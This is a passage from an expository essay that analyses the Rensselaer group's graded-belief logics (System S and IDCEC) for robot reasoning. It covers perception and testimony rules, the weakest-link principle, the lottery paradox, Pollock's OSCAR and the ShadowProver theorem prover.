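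The group has changed the number of levels several times, so the same level number can mean different things in different papers. The 2022 paper has thirteen levels, from −6 to 6, with an extra "very likely" between "likely" and "overwhelmingly likely". "Evident" is level 5 there, and level 4 is "overwhelmingly likely". RAIR Lab's web page *The Deontic Cognitive Event Calculus (DCEC)* lists a nine-valued version as in development. The levels below are the eleven in the table unless the text says otherwise.

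### What a robot perceives

In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's 2017 system, an agent that perceived φ believed it with certainty (grade 5) from then on. Two disagreeing sensors broke the ordering that the whole system rests on, because they made the agent certain of both φ and ¬φ. Since certainty brings every lower grade with it, believing φ was then both more and less reasonable than believing ¬φ, which the reasonableness relation forbids.

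The later rule stops one level lower:

from P(a, t, φ), infer B⁴(a, t, φ)

Bringsjord and colleagues rate beliefs based on perception as evident rather than certain, because what we perceive in the external world might be an illusion. They rate even their correct solution to the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle about a game show, as evident, because anyone reasoning about the game relies on having perceived it correctly.

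The rule helps most when a single reading is false. When the wall-penetrating radar wrongly reports attackers in the disused hospital, the robot now gets B⁴(r, t, α), a statement about what it believes. No rule derives α from this statement, so the robot does not treat the mistake as fact.

This works only if the robot stops using DCEC's own rule for perception. Bringsjord and colleagues describe IDCEC's rules as building on DCEC's, and their list of DCEC rules still includes the one that turns a percept into knowledge. A robot with both rules still treats α as a fact, so the belief at level 4 gives it no protection. Bringsjord and colleagues presumably want the graded rule to replace the older one wherever an agent perceives the outside world, but someone has to write that restriction into the theorem prover.

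### What others tell it

DCEC's testimony rule gives the hearer a belief about the speaker's belief, and nothing about the world. IDCEC adds a rule that does:

from S(s, a, t₁, φ) and t₁ < t₂, infer B¹(a, t₂, φ)

If agent s tells agent a that the building is empty, then a moment later agent a finds this more likely than not. This helps a robot that depends on other machines' reports, because it no longer needs a special rule about whom to trust before it can learn from them.

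The level is the same for every speaker and for any number of speakers. Bringsjord and colleagues conclude that the many people who insist a Monty Hall contestant gains nothing by switching doors can support a belief at level 1 but no higher. This cap is useful there because those people are wrong, but it is less useful if ten strangers in different streets each tell a robot that the bridge ahead has collapsed, since the robot is only as confident after the tenth report as it was after the first.

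Oddly, a witness who passes on hearsay has less effect on the robot's beliefs if she names her source. Suppose Alice tells the robot, "Bob told me the building is empty." The robot believes at level 1 that Bob told her so. It can infer, still at level 1, that Alice finds it more likely than not that the building is empty, but it can't derive any belief of its own about the building from this. If Alice instead tells the robot that the building is empty, without mentioning Bob, the robot believes it at level 1, just as it would if she had checked inside.

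A designer must also decide what counts as perceiving and what counts as being told. A camera reading gives level 4 if the camera is part of the robot, but level 1 if the camera belongs to a second robot that sends the reading in a message, even if the picture is identical.

### Where the other levels come from

Perception and testimony assign only two of the eleven levels, 1 and 4. Reasoning from them can't produce level 2 or 3, because a conclusion takes the level of its weakest premise. In practice, a designer supplies the intermediate levels by writing down a generalisation or background fact and choosing a level for it.

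The 2022 paper illustrates this with a standard puzzle: was Richard Nixon a pacifist, given that he was both a Quaker and a Republican, and that Quakers are pacifists and Republicans are not? On that paper's thirteen-level scale, Giancola and colleagues put "Nixon was a Republican" at 5, evident, because Nixon had formally registered as one. They put "Nixon was a Quaker" at 1 because both of his parents were Quakers, which they think makes it "more likely than not or likely" that he was too. Those are two different levels, and the paper gives no procedure for choosing between them. The choice doesn't change the result here, because the argument that Nixon was not a pacifist comes out at level 3 and wins either way, but it would have if that argument had been slightly weaker.

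Bringsjord and colleagues reserve level 5, the top level, for beliefs about mathematical propositions, but they haven't always restricted it this way. In another example from 2022, an agent is certain of something non-mathematical, that Mary's mother knows that Mary's father knows that Mary has an essay to finish. They were stipulating the premises of a logic exercise, which is reasonable, but a robot that takes its premises from a human operator will need a policy on whether to treat them as certain.

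### How long a belief lasts

In DCEC, an agent never stops believing anything. IDCEC's persistence rule carries a belief forward at the same level until the robot can refute it:

from B^σ(a, t₁, φ) and t₁ < t₂, infer B^σ(a, t₂, φ), provided that the knowledge base does not prove ¬B^σ(a, t₂, φ)

The proviso makes this reasoning defeasible, meaning that new information can undo a conclusion the agent has already drawn.

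Suppose a delivery robot sees a pedestrian standing at the kerb at noon and then turns a corner. At five past twelve it needs to know whether the kerb is clear. Its belief depends on how the designer wrote φ. If φ is "the pedestrian is at the kerb at noon", keeping it at level 4 does no harm, because later events can't change where the pedestrian was at noon. But a designer may leave the time out, as Bringsjord and colleagues do in their puzzle-solving example when they write that a blue square is at a certain location. "The pedestrian is at the kerb" is then still evident at five past twelve, and would still be evident at midnight, because the level doesn't fall over time. A person would be sure of the pedestrian's position after two seconds but have very little idea of it after an hour.

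In *Perceiving and Reasoning about a Changing World*, the philosopher John Pollock includes the time in every belief that comes from perception. If a robot sees a pedestrian at noon and an empty kerb at 12:05, the two beliefs don't conflict, because they are about different times. This is probably the right convention for IDCEC too, although the robot would still need a way to infer what is true now from what it saw at noon.

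The refutation step also has a gap. If the robot uses the undated formula, looks again at five past twelve and sees an empty kerb, it now has B⁴ for "the pedestrian is not at the kerb", which by the equivalence is B⁻⁴ for "the pedestrian is at the kerb". To drop the old belief, though, the robot has to prove that it does *not* hold that sentence at level +4. That proof needs another principle, that an agent holds a proposition at only one level at a time. The selection of rules that Bringsjord and colleagues print doesn't include such a principle. They clearly want something like it, because the agent in their drone scenario moves from "more likely than not" to "unlikely" as better evidence comes in.

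Adding the principle on its own would let weak testimony erase a stronger belief based on perception. Let φ be the dated sentence "the pedestrian was at the kerb at noon", which the robot believes at level 4 because it saw the pedestrian there. At five past, a passer-by tells the robot that nobody was there at noon. The testimony rule has no proviso, so the robot believes ¬φ at level 1 and therefore φ at level −1. By the new principle it doesn't hold φ at level 4, and the persistence rule lets the old belief lapse. Any rule for replacing beliefs therefore has to compare their levels before it discards one.

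### The two sensors again

The robot r has a camera that delivers φ, "this person is inside this building at this moment", and a radar that delivers ¬φ. Assume that the designer has removed DCEC's rule from perception to knowledge. The proof now begins:

1. P(r, t, φ), from the camera.
2. P(r, t, ¬φ), from the radar.
3. B⁴(r, t, φ), from line 1.
4. B⁴(r, t, ¬φ), from line 2.

Neither φ nor ¬φ appears as a fact, so the contradiction can't spread to the knowledge base's information about other agents, which is a large improvement on the original calculus.

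As a second safeguard, IDCEC allows an agent to draw a conclusion from several of its beliefs only if those beliefs don't contradict each other. So r can't combine lines 3 and 4 to infer that it ought to demolish the building.

It can get there in two steps, however. Let ψ be "r ought to demolish the building".

5. B⁴(r, t, φ or ψ), from line 3 alone. The single premise φ is consistent, so the rule allows it.
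6. B⁴(r, t, ψ), from lines 4 and 5. The premises are "¬φ" and "φ or ψ", which are consistent with each other, so the rule allows this too.

The same steps give r the belief, also at level 4, that it ought not to demolish the building. The safeguard fails because it checks only the premises of the current step, and by line 5 the conflict is in the previous step. A stricter version would trace each belief to the percepts it is based on and require all of those percepts to be consistent. Line 6 would then fail because it depends on both the camera and the radar.

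Even with that repair, r still finds it evident that the person is inside and evident that the person is not. The levels give r no way to choose between these beliefs, because both came from perception, which always gives 4. Requiring an agent to hold each proposition at only one level doesn't help, because lines 3 and 4 put φ at both 4 and −4. r's knowledge base would then contradict itself, and the program could again prove anything. IDCEC needs another rule about which sensor to prefer, or at least one that moves r to level 0 while it finds out.

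### A good camera and a bad one

Suppose one camera is wrong about once in a thousand readings and another about four hundred times. All these readings enter the robot's knowledge base at level 4. Even the less accurate camera's readings therefore outrank the testimony of any human witness, however trustworthy, because testimony can enter only at level 1.

The most serious weakness of assigning levels by source is that the perception rule doesn't factor in how reliable a sensor is, even though the levels are meant to let a robot deal with unreliable perception.

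Pollock's system, which Bringsjord and colleagues regard as the closest earlier relative of their own, does take reliability into account. Pollock treats a percept as a reason to believe something, with a strength between 0 and 1. If a percept of that kind is correct with probability p, its strength is 2(p − 0.5). The good camera's readings have a strength of 0.998 and the bad camera's 0.2, while a camera that is right half the time provides no reason for belief.

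The strength can also change with the circumstances. Pollock's example is someone wearing rose-coloured glasses. The glasses weaken the inference from "it looks red" to "it is red", though they are no evidence that the object isn't red. A robot built this way could trust its lens less when it notices condensation on it. IDCEC's perception rule is unconditional, so a robot using it would still find everything it sees evident, even if it knew its lens was wet.

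Pollock's approach takes more work to set up, because someone has to supply the probabilities for each sensor and each kind of circumstance that affects it. Deciding which circumstances count also raises a logical problem. Anyone born in the first second of the twentieth century trivially fits the description "born in that second or wearing rose-coloured glasses", and most people who fit it are wearing the glasses. That would be an absurd reason to distrust the person's eyes. Pollock rules out such descriptions but concedes that there is no generally accepted theory of how to recognise them.

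A designer who prefers to stay within IDCEC can work around the fixed level. One option is to enter the bad camera's output as testimony, at level 1, and count only good sensors as perception. This gives two classes of sensor, which may be enough for a simple robot. Another option is to correct the levels afterwards, as Bringsjord and colleagues do in the drone scenario. Their background rules multiply the radar's level by a quarter and the low-flying drone's by a half, so perception through the radar counts as 1 and perception through the drone's camera as 2. They set these weights by hand for one mission. Multiplying a ranking is also strange, because it assumes that "likely" is half of "evident", and a weight of one third would produce 4/3, which isn't a level.

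The more obvious remedy is to convert a detector's confidence into a level. Most modern object detectors give a confidence score to each object they find, and a designer could assign level 4 to scores above some threshold, level 3 to a lower band, and so on. The 2024 perception rule has no place for such a score, since a percept in IDCEC consists of an agent, a moment and a formula. A score would be easy to add to the formalism, but the designer would have to justify the thresholds, and the scores would have to match how often the detector is right, which would make them the probabilities that the levels were supposed to make unnecessary.

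Some researchers would keep the numerical probabilities. *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners* (Upreti, Ciupa and Belle, 2025) outlines a framework for machine ethics that combines probabilistic reasoning with explicit representation of knowledge. Such a system could keep a detector's confidence as a probability for as long as that was useful.

### PERI.2 in the fog

The group tests impaired perception with a physical robot, PERI.2, using the puzzle Meta-Forms. PERI.2 looks at each picture clue through its cameras, turns it into a formula about where certain pieces can go, and tries to prove where a piece belongs before picking it up.

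The clue about the blue square leaves four possible locations, and PERI.2 has to use other clues to eliminate three of them. In clear air, after automated reasoning that Bringsjord and colleagues call rather long, PERI.2 proved that the square belonged at location 4 and formed the intention to put it there.

They describe the result as knowledge, in the traditional sense of justified true belief. The proof supplies the justification, and the experimenters, who know the solution to the puzzle, can confirm that the square does belong at location 4. PERI.2 has only the proof and the percepts the proof starts from. If it had misread a colour, its belief would have looked just as justified given the information it had.

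When fog hid three of the clues, PERI.2 couldn't narrow the possibilities down to one, so it rightly didn't place the piece. The experiment doesn't show a robot acting on a graded belief, because the likelihood levels played no part in that decision. The fog removed clues completely, so PERI.2 had fewer premises, and the remaining ones were as strong as before. The formula that Bringsjord and colleagues print for the blue-square clue has no level on it, and a robot running plain DCEC would have stopped at the same point for the same reason.

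A thinner fog would make a better test, because PERI.2 might then see a clue just well enough to think it probably showed a blue square and not a blue circle. The robot would need to hold that belief at level 1 or 2, work out what followed at that level, and decide whether this was enough to justify moving a piece. The current perception rule would skip these steps. Either the vision software would report nothing, as in the actual experiment, or it would report a blue square and PERI.2 would treat it as evident.

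### On the road

Graded belief looks most useful in driving, because a driver constantly has to guess what other people are about to do. Giancola applied IDCEC to autonomous-driving problems. In IDCEC, you might reason about the driver who speeds up towards a red light as follows. You perceive the car accelerating and its light turning red, so you believe both facts at level 4. If you also believe at level 3 that a driver who accelerates towards a red light will go through it, you conclude at level 3 that this driver will go through.

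On this reconstruction, the conclusion's level comes from the generalisation, and somebody has to choose that level. What you saw has little effect on it. Giancola calls the conclusion "highly likely", which isn't on the eleven-level scale and could reasonably mean either 2 or 3.

*Adjudication of Symbolic & Connectionist Arguments in Autonomous-Driving AI* (Giancola, Bringsjord and colleagues, 2020) examines an accident in March 2018 in which a self-driving Uber car, travelling at 44 miles an hour, killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a four-lane road. The car's radar detected her about 5.6 seconds before the collision, and its lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, detected her less than half a second later. The lidar software then classified her as "other", "vehicle", "other" again and, with 2.6 seconds left, "bicycle". Each time the classification changed, the driving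 system discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as stationary. The car began to brake 0.2 seconds before it hit her.

Giancola and colleagues propose running several reasoning programs side by side and having another program, the adjudicator, settle their disagreements. In their reconstruction, r₁ reasons as the Uber system did, and r₂ keeps its record of the pedestrian's movements however the lidar classifies her. The numbers in brackets are likelihood levels.

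| Moment | r₁ believes | r₂ believes |
|---|---|---|
| Radar first detects her | She is stationary (1), so no collision (1) | She is stationary (1), so no collision (1) |
| Lidar first detects her | She is stationary (1), so no collision (1) | She is moving (2) and has not seen the car (2), so there will be a collision (2) |
| Shortly afterwards | No need to brake (1) | The car needs to brake (2) |

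The adjudicator picks the stronger belief, and the car brakes. An ordinary theorem prover found a simplified version of each proof in about a third of a second. The researchers estimate that the car would have had 4.85 seconds to slow down or steer away, probably enough to miss her.

The timing is encouraging, but it applies only to the simplified proofs. A reasoner that could generate the full graded versions had not yet been built. It's also doubtful that the grades contribute much to the rescue. The pedestrian is saved because r₂ stored a record of where she was. A car with no levels and no adjudicator would also have braked if it had kept that record and reasoned from it. The levels matter only because r₁ is also present and reached the opposite conclusion.

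Giancola and colleagues give r₂ the higher level because its belief draws on several observations, while r₁'s draws on single ones. This principle is sensible and, unlike the later perception rule, lets evidence add up. If r₁ had perceived that the pedestrian was stationary and r₂ had perceived that she was moving, the 2024 rule would have put both beliefs at level 4. The two arguments would then have been equally strong, and the adjudicator would have had no reason to brake.

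## How strength passes from premises to conclusions, and the lottery paradox

A robot has to infer most of what it acts on. To conclude that a pedestrian is about to step into its path, a self-driving car may need one belief about where she is and another about whether she has seen the car, and it may hold these beliefs at different levels. Both Rensselaer systems give a conclusion the strength of the weakest belief in its proof. This rule is very easy to compute, but it takes no account of how many beliefs the proof uses, so an agent that combines enough probable beliefs can rate a conclusion as probable when it is almost certainly false.

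### The two rules

System S, the five-grade system of 2017, passes strength along a proof as follows:

from B^s₁(a, t₁, φ₁), …, B^sₘ(a, tₘ, φₘ), where φ₁, …, φₘ together prove φ, infer B^s(a, t, φ), where s is the smallest of s₁, …, sₘ

Here t is any moment later than t₁, …, tₘ. The rule applies only if the strongest and weakest premises differ by at most u grades. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord set u to 2 by default, so an agent can combine a certainty (grade 5) with something beyond reasonable doubt (grade 3), but not with something that has only some presumption in its favour (grade 2).

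IDCEC keeps the minimum and drops the limit on gaps. In its place, Bringsjord and colleagues require the premises to be consistent with one another:

from B^σ₁(a, t, φ₁), …, B^σₘ(a, t, φₘ), where φ₁, …, φₘ together prove φ and do not together prove a contradiction, infer B^σ(a, t, φ), where σ is the smallest of σ₁, …, σₘ

This rule explains the levels in the Monty Hall problem. The correct argument combines mathematics (level 5) with perception (level 4), so its conclusion gets level 4. The popular but wrong argument includes a step at level 1, so its conclusion gets level 1, however strong its other steps are.

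The IDCEC rule accepts only premises with levels from 0 to 5. Allowing negative levels could produce wrong conclusions. For example, "the moon is made of cheese" implies "the moon is made of cheese or 2 + 2 = 4". If an agent could reason from the first statement at level −5, the minimum rule would make the second one certainly false, even though it is true.

The range should probably have excluded level 0 too. An agent that finds "heads" counterbalanced can infer "heads or tails" at level 0. Since believing a statement at level 0 is equivalent to believing its negation at level 0, the agent then also finds it counterbalanced that the coin will land neither heads nor tails. Starting the range at 1 would prevent this.

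### Pollock's weakest link

Bringsjord and colleagues call their rule WLP, presumably for "weakest link principle", John Pollock's name for the same idea. Pollock (1940–2009), a philosopher at the University of Arizona, developed one of the first formal systems for inference from arguments, according to *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*. The system became a program called OSCAR, which Pollock presents in *OSCAR* as a design for agents that must act while knowing very little about the world.

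OSCAR builds arguments and stores them as a graph, whose links join conclusions to their support and to whatever would defeat them. It then computes which conclusions survive. The search for further arguments never ends, so an agent acts on the conclusions that have survived so far and may have to give them up later. Pollock believed that OSCAR was the only working program that tried to take account of how strong different inferences are, but he wasn't confident that it did so correctly.

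Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, states the principle that the conclusion of an unopposed argument is as well justified as its least justified premise, or as its weakest inference if that is weaker still. The inference from "it looks red" to "it is red", for example, has its own strength. IDCEC's rule mentions only premises, but this matters less than it seems to because, as Pollock points out, one can rewrite any such inference as a conditional, "if it looks red, it is red", and add it as a premise with the same strength. The rest of the argument is then pure deduction.

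To defend the principle, Pollock imagines an argument with 100 independent premises, each with a probability of 0.99, so the probability that all of them are true is only about 0.37. If justification worked like probability, nobody could be justified in using all 100 together. Yet an engineer building a bridge will readily compute the size of a girder from 100 independent measurements. Pollock concludes that beliefs deduced from justified beliefs are also justified, so adding premises can't in itself weaken the conclusion.

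But another explanation for the engineer's confidence is that the girder doesn't need all 100 measurements to be right. Small errors partly cancel out, and engineers make girders stronger than the calculation requires. So the girder can be very likely to hold even though there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one measurement is wrong. A sensible engineer wouldn't build the bridge if a single wrong measurement were enough to bring it down.

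### A lottery with a trillion tickets

The philosopher Henry Kyburg thought that adding premises could weaken a conclusion. His lottery paradox, from 1961, is the best-known case. Suppose a fair lottery has a million tickets, and exactly one will win. Your ticket has one chance in a million, so it seems reasonable to believe that it will lose. The same goes for every other ticket. If you combine these beliefs, you believe that no ticket will win, although you know that one will.

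Kyburg blamed the lottery paradox on combining separately accepted beliefs into a conjunction. "P and Q" can be less probable than either P or Q alone, and he called the habit of ignoring this "conjunctivitis".

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord let the agent combine its beliefs and try to solve the problem by grading them. Their lottery has a trillion tickets. They set out four strands of reasoning, of which the first two produce the paradox and the others add grades to it:

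1. *Some ticket wins.* The agent believes an accurate description of the lottery, which proves that one of the tickets will win.
2. *No ticket wins.* Each ticket's chance is one in a trillion. That is smaller than the chance that a door will fall off a passing 747 and flatten you if you step outside a minute from now. You rationally believe that this won't happen, so the agent can rationally believe of each ticket that it will lose. It joins these beliefs together and, using the description of the lottery again, concludes that no ticket wins.
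3. *Some ticket wins, at grade 5.* The agent is certain of the description, so it is certain of what the description proves.
4. *No ticket wins, at grade 2.* Each ticket is more likely to lose than to win, which gives "this ticket will lose" some presumption in its favour. The agent then repeats the steps of strand 2, and the conclusion keeps grade 2.

The agent is certain that some ticket wins, but also believes, with some presumption, that none does. In an ungraded logic, it could combine these beliefs and prove anything. Here the beliefs are three grades apart and u is 2, so the rule for combining them doesn't apply.

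### Getting round the gap

Strand 4 breaks the same limit. To get from "ticket 1 loses, ticket 2 loses, and so on" to "no ticket wins", the agent needs the premise that these are all the tickets. This premise comes from the description of the lottery and has grade 5, while the long conjunction has grade 2, so the rule forbids the step. Even without this step, the agent contradicts itself, because it already believes at grade 2 that each of the trillion tickets loses and at grade 5 that one of them wins.

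Govindarajulu and Bringsjord could reply that the agent may weaken the premise first. By their theorem, a higher grade implies every lower one, so whatever is certain is also evident. At grade 4 the premise is only two grades above the conjunction, and strand 4 goes through. But the agent can weaken its other certainties in the same way:

1. "Some ticket wins" has grade 5, from strand 3.
2. "No ticket wins" has grade 2, from strand 4.
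3. "Some ticket wins" has grade 4, from line 1, because a higher grade implies a lower one.
4. ψ has grade 2, from lines 2 and 3, where ψ is any formula at all.

The agent now has some presumption in favour of every statement in its language. Changing u wouldn't help, because an agent can always weaken all its premises to the grade of the weakest one. This leaves no gap between them, and the conclusion gets the same grade as under the minimum rule. As long as the theorem holds, the limit makes the proof longer but never prevents a conclusion.

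Giving up the theorem isn't enough either. Suppose the agent is also the detective who believes beyond reasonable doubt that Alice is the murderer. "Some ticket wins" follows trivially from "some ticket wins" and "Alice is the murderer". These premises have grades 5 and 3, so the rule lets the agent infer at grade 3 that some ticket wins. The agent can then combine this with the grade-2 belief that none does. Any belief of grade 3 or 4, on any subject, can be used in the same way.

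A designer could close both routes by applying the limit to the highest grade that the agent can prove for each premise, but this would rule out a lot of good reasoning. An agent that is certain that every guard carries a radio, and has some presumption that the man at the gate is a guard, couldn't infer even a presumption that he carries a radio. Since perception produces certainty in the 2017 system, a robot could never combine what it sees with a rule of thumb of grade 2.

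Even if the agent never combined its two beliefs about the lottery, holding both would break the system's requirements. An agent that is certain of a statement also believes it at grade 2, so this agent believes a statement and its negation at the same grade. That violates the consistency condition and makes each belief more reasonable than the other, just as two disagreeing sensors did in system S.

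The paradox arises even in a raffle with three tickets. Each ticket has a two-in-three chance of losing, which is enough for grade 2. By the reasoning of strand 4, the agent then has some presumption that nobody will win.

### The same lottery in IDCEC

Suppose a designer gives an IDCEC agent the belief that each ticket will lose at level 3, overwhelmingly likely, and treats the description of the lottery as certain. The agent can still conclude at level 3 that no ticket wins, because the beliefs about the tickets don't contradict one another or the premise that these are all the tickets. What it can't do is combine this conclusion with its certainty that some ticket wins. The consistency requirement blocks that step, and with it the direct route to believing everything. (The detour that defeated this safeguard in the case of the two sensors also works here. Assume from now on that the designer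 has adopted the stricter version, which traces each belief back to its sources.)

The agent ends up believing it overwhelmingly likely that no ticket wins while being certain that one does. Bringsjord and colleagues intend stronger statements to defeat weaker ones, so the agent would presumably drop the weaker belief.

The individual tickets are harder to deal with. Suppose the agent combines its beliefs that tickets 2 to one trillion will lose with its certainty that some ticket wins. These premises prove that ticket 1 wins. The weakest premise has level 3, so the agent finds it overwhelmingly likely that ticket 1 will win, although its chance is one in a trillion. The same argument works for every ticket. Tracing the sources doesn't help, because these premises are consistent. Comparing strengths doesn't help either, because the agent also believes at level 3 that ticket 1 will lose.

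Pollock makes this argument part of the solution. For each ticket, OSCAR has a reason to think it will lose and an equally good reason to think it will win, since all the others will lose. The two arguments defeat each other, so OSCAR withholds judgement on whether the ticket will win. It can still believe that the ticket is highly unlikely to win, which causes no contradiction.

Pollock's "lottery paradox paradox" concerns how the agent learned about the lottery. Suppose it read a description of the lottery in a newspaper. If every ticket loses, the description is false, so the agent's beliefs that each ticket will lose seem to give it a reason to reject the report they came from. An early version of Pollock's theory handled this case incorrectly. A later version takes into account each way of settling the conflicts between arguments. Each way rejects "this ticket will lose" for at least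 one ticket, so none supports the conclusion that all the tickets will lose, and the agent continues to believe the newspaper.

The weakest-link principle is useful in Pollock's biased lottery of ten tickets, where ticket 1 has a one-in-a-million chance of winning and each of the others has a chance of about one in nine. The argument that ticket 1 will lose rests on a probability of 0.999999. The argument that it will win assumes that each of the other tickets will lose, and each of those assumptions has a probability of only about 0.89. The first argument is stronger, so the agent can reasonably believe that ticket 1 will lose while withholding judgement about the rest. System S can't make this distinction from the probabilities, because every probability above one half gives only grade 2.

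### Fourteen rooms

In a lottery, the agent has a belief that contradicts the bad conclusion, but in most other cases it won't. Suppose a robot has to check that a 14-room building is empty before a demolition, and it finds each room empty. Its findings are right 95 per cent of the time, its errors are independent, and the designer has assigned findings this reliable to level 3, beyond reasonable doubt.

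The robot infers from these 14 beliefs, at level 3, that the building is empty. But the probability that all 14 rooms are empty is 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.49. The robot therefore believes it is overwhelmingly unlikely that somebody is inside, when it is in fact slightly more likely than not.

| Rooms | Probability that all are empty | Level of "the building is empty" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 3 |
| 5 | 77% | 3 |
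| 14 | 49% | 3 |
| 50 | 8% | 3 |
| 200 | 0.004% | 3 |

The consistency requirement doesn't help, because the building could be empty. Letting stronger arguments defeat weaker ones doesn't help either, because the robot has no argument that the building is occupied. The danger comes from 14 small chances of error, none of which is a reason to think that any particular room is occupied.

In system S, the example also contradicts the definition of the grades. Each room has a 95 per cent chance of being empty, so "this room is empty" gets grade 2, and the minimum rule gives "the building is empty" grade 2 too. But the agent can also compare the probabilities directly. The building has a 49 per cent chance of being empty and a 51 per cent chance of not being empty, so this comparison gives grade 2 to "the building is not empty" instead.

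How inaccurate the minimum rule is depends on how the errors are related. If the robot goes wrong only when smoke fills the whole building, it may be wrong about every room at once or about none. The probability that all the rooms are empty is then 95 per cent, and the minimum rule is right. If the robot is never wrong about more than one room at a time, the 14 chances of error add up to 70 per cent, leaving only a 30 per cent chance that the building is empty. The minimum rule always gives the best-case probability. A lottery is the worst case, because exactly one of the beliefs about the tickets must be false. The trillion chances of error, each one in a trillion, add up to 1, leaving no chance that every ticket loses.

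Long safety arguments often have the same structure as the argument about the rooms. To show that a machine may safely start, its designers might have to show that the brakes work, the map is up to date, the operator has cleared the area and much else, and one failure may be enough to hurt somebody. Under the minimum rule, they can add any number of premises at the existing level without weakening the conclusion. Improving most of the premises may not strengthen the conclusion either. Suppose better sensors raise the probability that a room is empty from 95 to 99.9 per cent for 13 of the 14 rooms, and the designer moves those 13 premises up to level 4. The probability that the whole building is empty rises from 49 to about 94 per cent, but the conclusion stays at level 3 because of the remaining room.

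IDCEC could at least make this visible, because its proofs list their premises. A program could report that a conclusion has level 3 and depends on 14 premises at that level. A human supervisor would then have some reason to worry about the building with 200 rooms.

### The case for the minimum

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their rule "quite straightforward" and don't argue for it. Bringsjord and colleagues defend likelihoods in general on the grounds that people rarely use probabilities and usually get them wrong when they have to use them. Their example is the "Linda problem", in which most people judge it more probable that a woman called Linda is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. The minimum rule prevents this mistake because it never rates a conjunction above either of its parts. But it also never rates a conjunction below the weaker part, which is a milder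 mistake of the same kind.

Pollock gives the fullest defence in *Defeasible Reasoning and Degrees of Justification*. One argument is that necessary truths always have a probability of 1, so if justification worked like probability, everybody would have been fully justified in believing Fermat's last theorem before Andrew Wiles proved it. Pollock infers that a belief's justification must depend on the arguments the agent has actually constructed, and so needn't follow the laws of probability. This is a good reason to distinguish justification from probability, but Pollock needs a separate argument to show that justification should ignore an accumulation of risk.

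Pollock's separate argument is about computation. If a conjunction can be weaker than its parts, there has to be a rule for when it is. "P and P" shouldn't be weaker than P, and joining "P and Q" to "Q and P" shouldn't weaken anything either, because the two are equivalent. So the agent would have to check whether its premises are independent before discounting them, which requires recognising equivalent formulae. No procedure can always do this in first-order logic. In simpler logics a procedure exists, but it can take far too long for a calculation that has to run in the background of all the agent's reasoning. Pollock concludes that a conjunction's degree of justification has to be the minimum of its conjuncts' degrees, which an agent can always compute immediately.

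Pollock allows that the minimum doesn't fully determine a conclusion's strength in every kind of inference. In a generalisation from many observed cases, for instance, even weakly justified cases may add support, so the generalisation could be better justified than some of the observations behind it. This exception doesn't affect IDCEC's rule, which covers only conclusions that follow deductively from their premises.

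The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn would object to this style of argument. In *A Brief Comparison of Pollock's Defeasible Reasoning and Ranking Functions*, he complains that Pollock's theory is purely computational and can't justify its own basic rules of inference. The objection seems fair here. A robot can compute the minimum quickly, but that doesn't make it the right level of confidence about a building with 200 rooms.

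The computational argument overlooks that an agent can add up its premises' chances of error without checking whether they are independent. For the 14 rooms, this gives at most a 70 per cent chance that the robot has made a mistake somewhere, and the bound holds however the errors are related. If two premises are the same claim in different forms, the agent counts one risk twice and is more cautious than it needs to be, though too much caution is usually better than too little before a demolition. The addition takes hardly longer than finding a minimum, but an IDCEC agent can't do it because its levels have no error rates attached.

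## Searching for graded proofs by computer

A computer needs very little computation to take the minimum of a few levels. Finding the proof takes much more, because a program has to pick out, from everything an agent believes, the few formulae that together prove the conclusion. Very good provers already exist for ordinary first-order logic, so the Rensselaer group gives them as much of this work as possible. But first-order logic has no belief operators, let alone ones with levels.

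### Tagging beliefs with their context

In *Strength Factors*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord sketch a way to translate nested beliefs into first-order formulae. If a believes that b believes Q, the translation drops both belief operators and gives Q a tag that records who believes it and when:

B(a, t₁, B(b, t₂, Q)) becomes Q(context(a, t₁, b, t₂))

Suppose John believes that Mary believes two things: that every ground-floor door is locked, and that the fire exit is a ground-floor door. Both formulae get the same tag, so an ordinary prover can derive from them, under that tag, that the fire exit is locked. Translating this back gives John the belief that Mary believes the fire exit is locked. If John himself believes it is open, that belief has a different tag, so no contradiction arises.

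Govindarajulu and Bringsjord add that the full conversion is more nuanced, because it has to handle negation, equality, compound formulae and uncertainty. In the simple version, "a believes that Q is false" and "a does not believe Q" both become "not Q" under a's tag. An agent that withholds judgement, believing neither Q nor ¬Q, would then have both ¬Q and Q under its tag, which is a contradiction. For disjunctions, the simple version would not distinguish PERI.2's belief that the blue square is at location 1, 2, 4 or 5 from a definite belief in one of those locations, left unspecified.

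### ShadowProver

Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, describe the method behind ShadowProver, the group's theorem prover for DCEC. They reject two simpler designs. Treating "believes" as an ordinary predicate is fast but leads to contradictions, as in the case of Moe and the knife. Writing out all of DCEC's rules inside first-order logic is accurate but can be slow. ShadowProver instead alternates between two kinds of reasoning:

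1. Replace each modal formula, together with everything inside it, with a single symbol. This is its "shadow".
2. Ask a first-order prover, SNARK, to prove the goal from the shadowed formulae. If it succeeds, stop.
3. Otherwise, go back to the original formulae and apply the modal inference schemata. Reason forward inside each agent's beliefs too, running the same procedure on their contents.
4. If this produces new formulae, return to step 1. If not, report failure.

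In the paper's sample query, the prover must show that John believes "happy and smiling", given that he believes "happy" and believes "smiling". Shadowing reduces the two premises to p and q and the goal to r, so SNARK finds no proof. ShadowProver then reasons from the contents of John's beliefs, derives "happy and smiling", and adds John's belief in it to the premises. The shadow of that belief is r, so the next call to SNARK succeeds. Shadowing also solves the Moe problem, because it turns "the agent knows that the owner of the knife is the killer" into a single symbol with no name inside it to replace.

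Govindarajulu and colleagues give the algorithm for a small fragment of DCEC with belief, obligation and goals. They leave for later a proof that it is sound (it never proves anything that doesn't follow) and complete (it finds a proof whenever there is one). Soundness matters more for a robot that has to justify its actions, though an independent checker could catch an invalid proof from a faulty prover.

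### Adding the levels

The program ShadowAdjudicator handles IDCEC, and Giancola presents its algorithm in the dissertation. The program's documentation describes it as a reasoner that generates arguments and adjudicates between them, with ShadowProver as its backend. According to the slides *Reasoning with Inconsistency*, it applies the schemata for graded arguments and calls ShadowProver for the sub-proofs.

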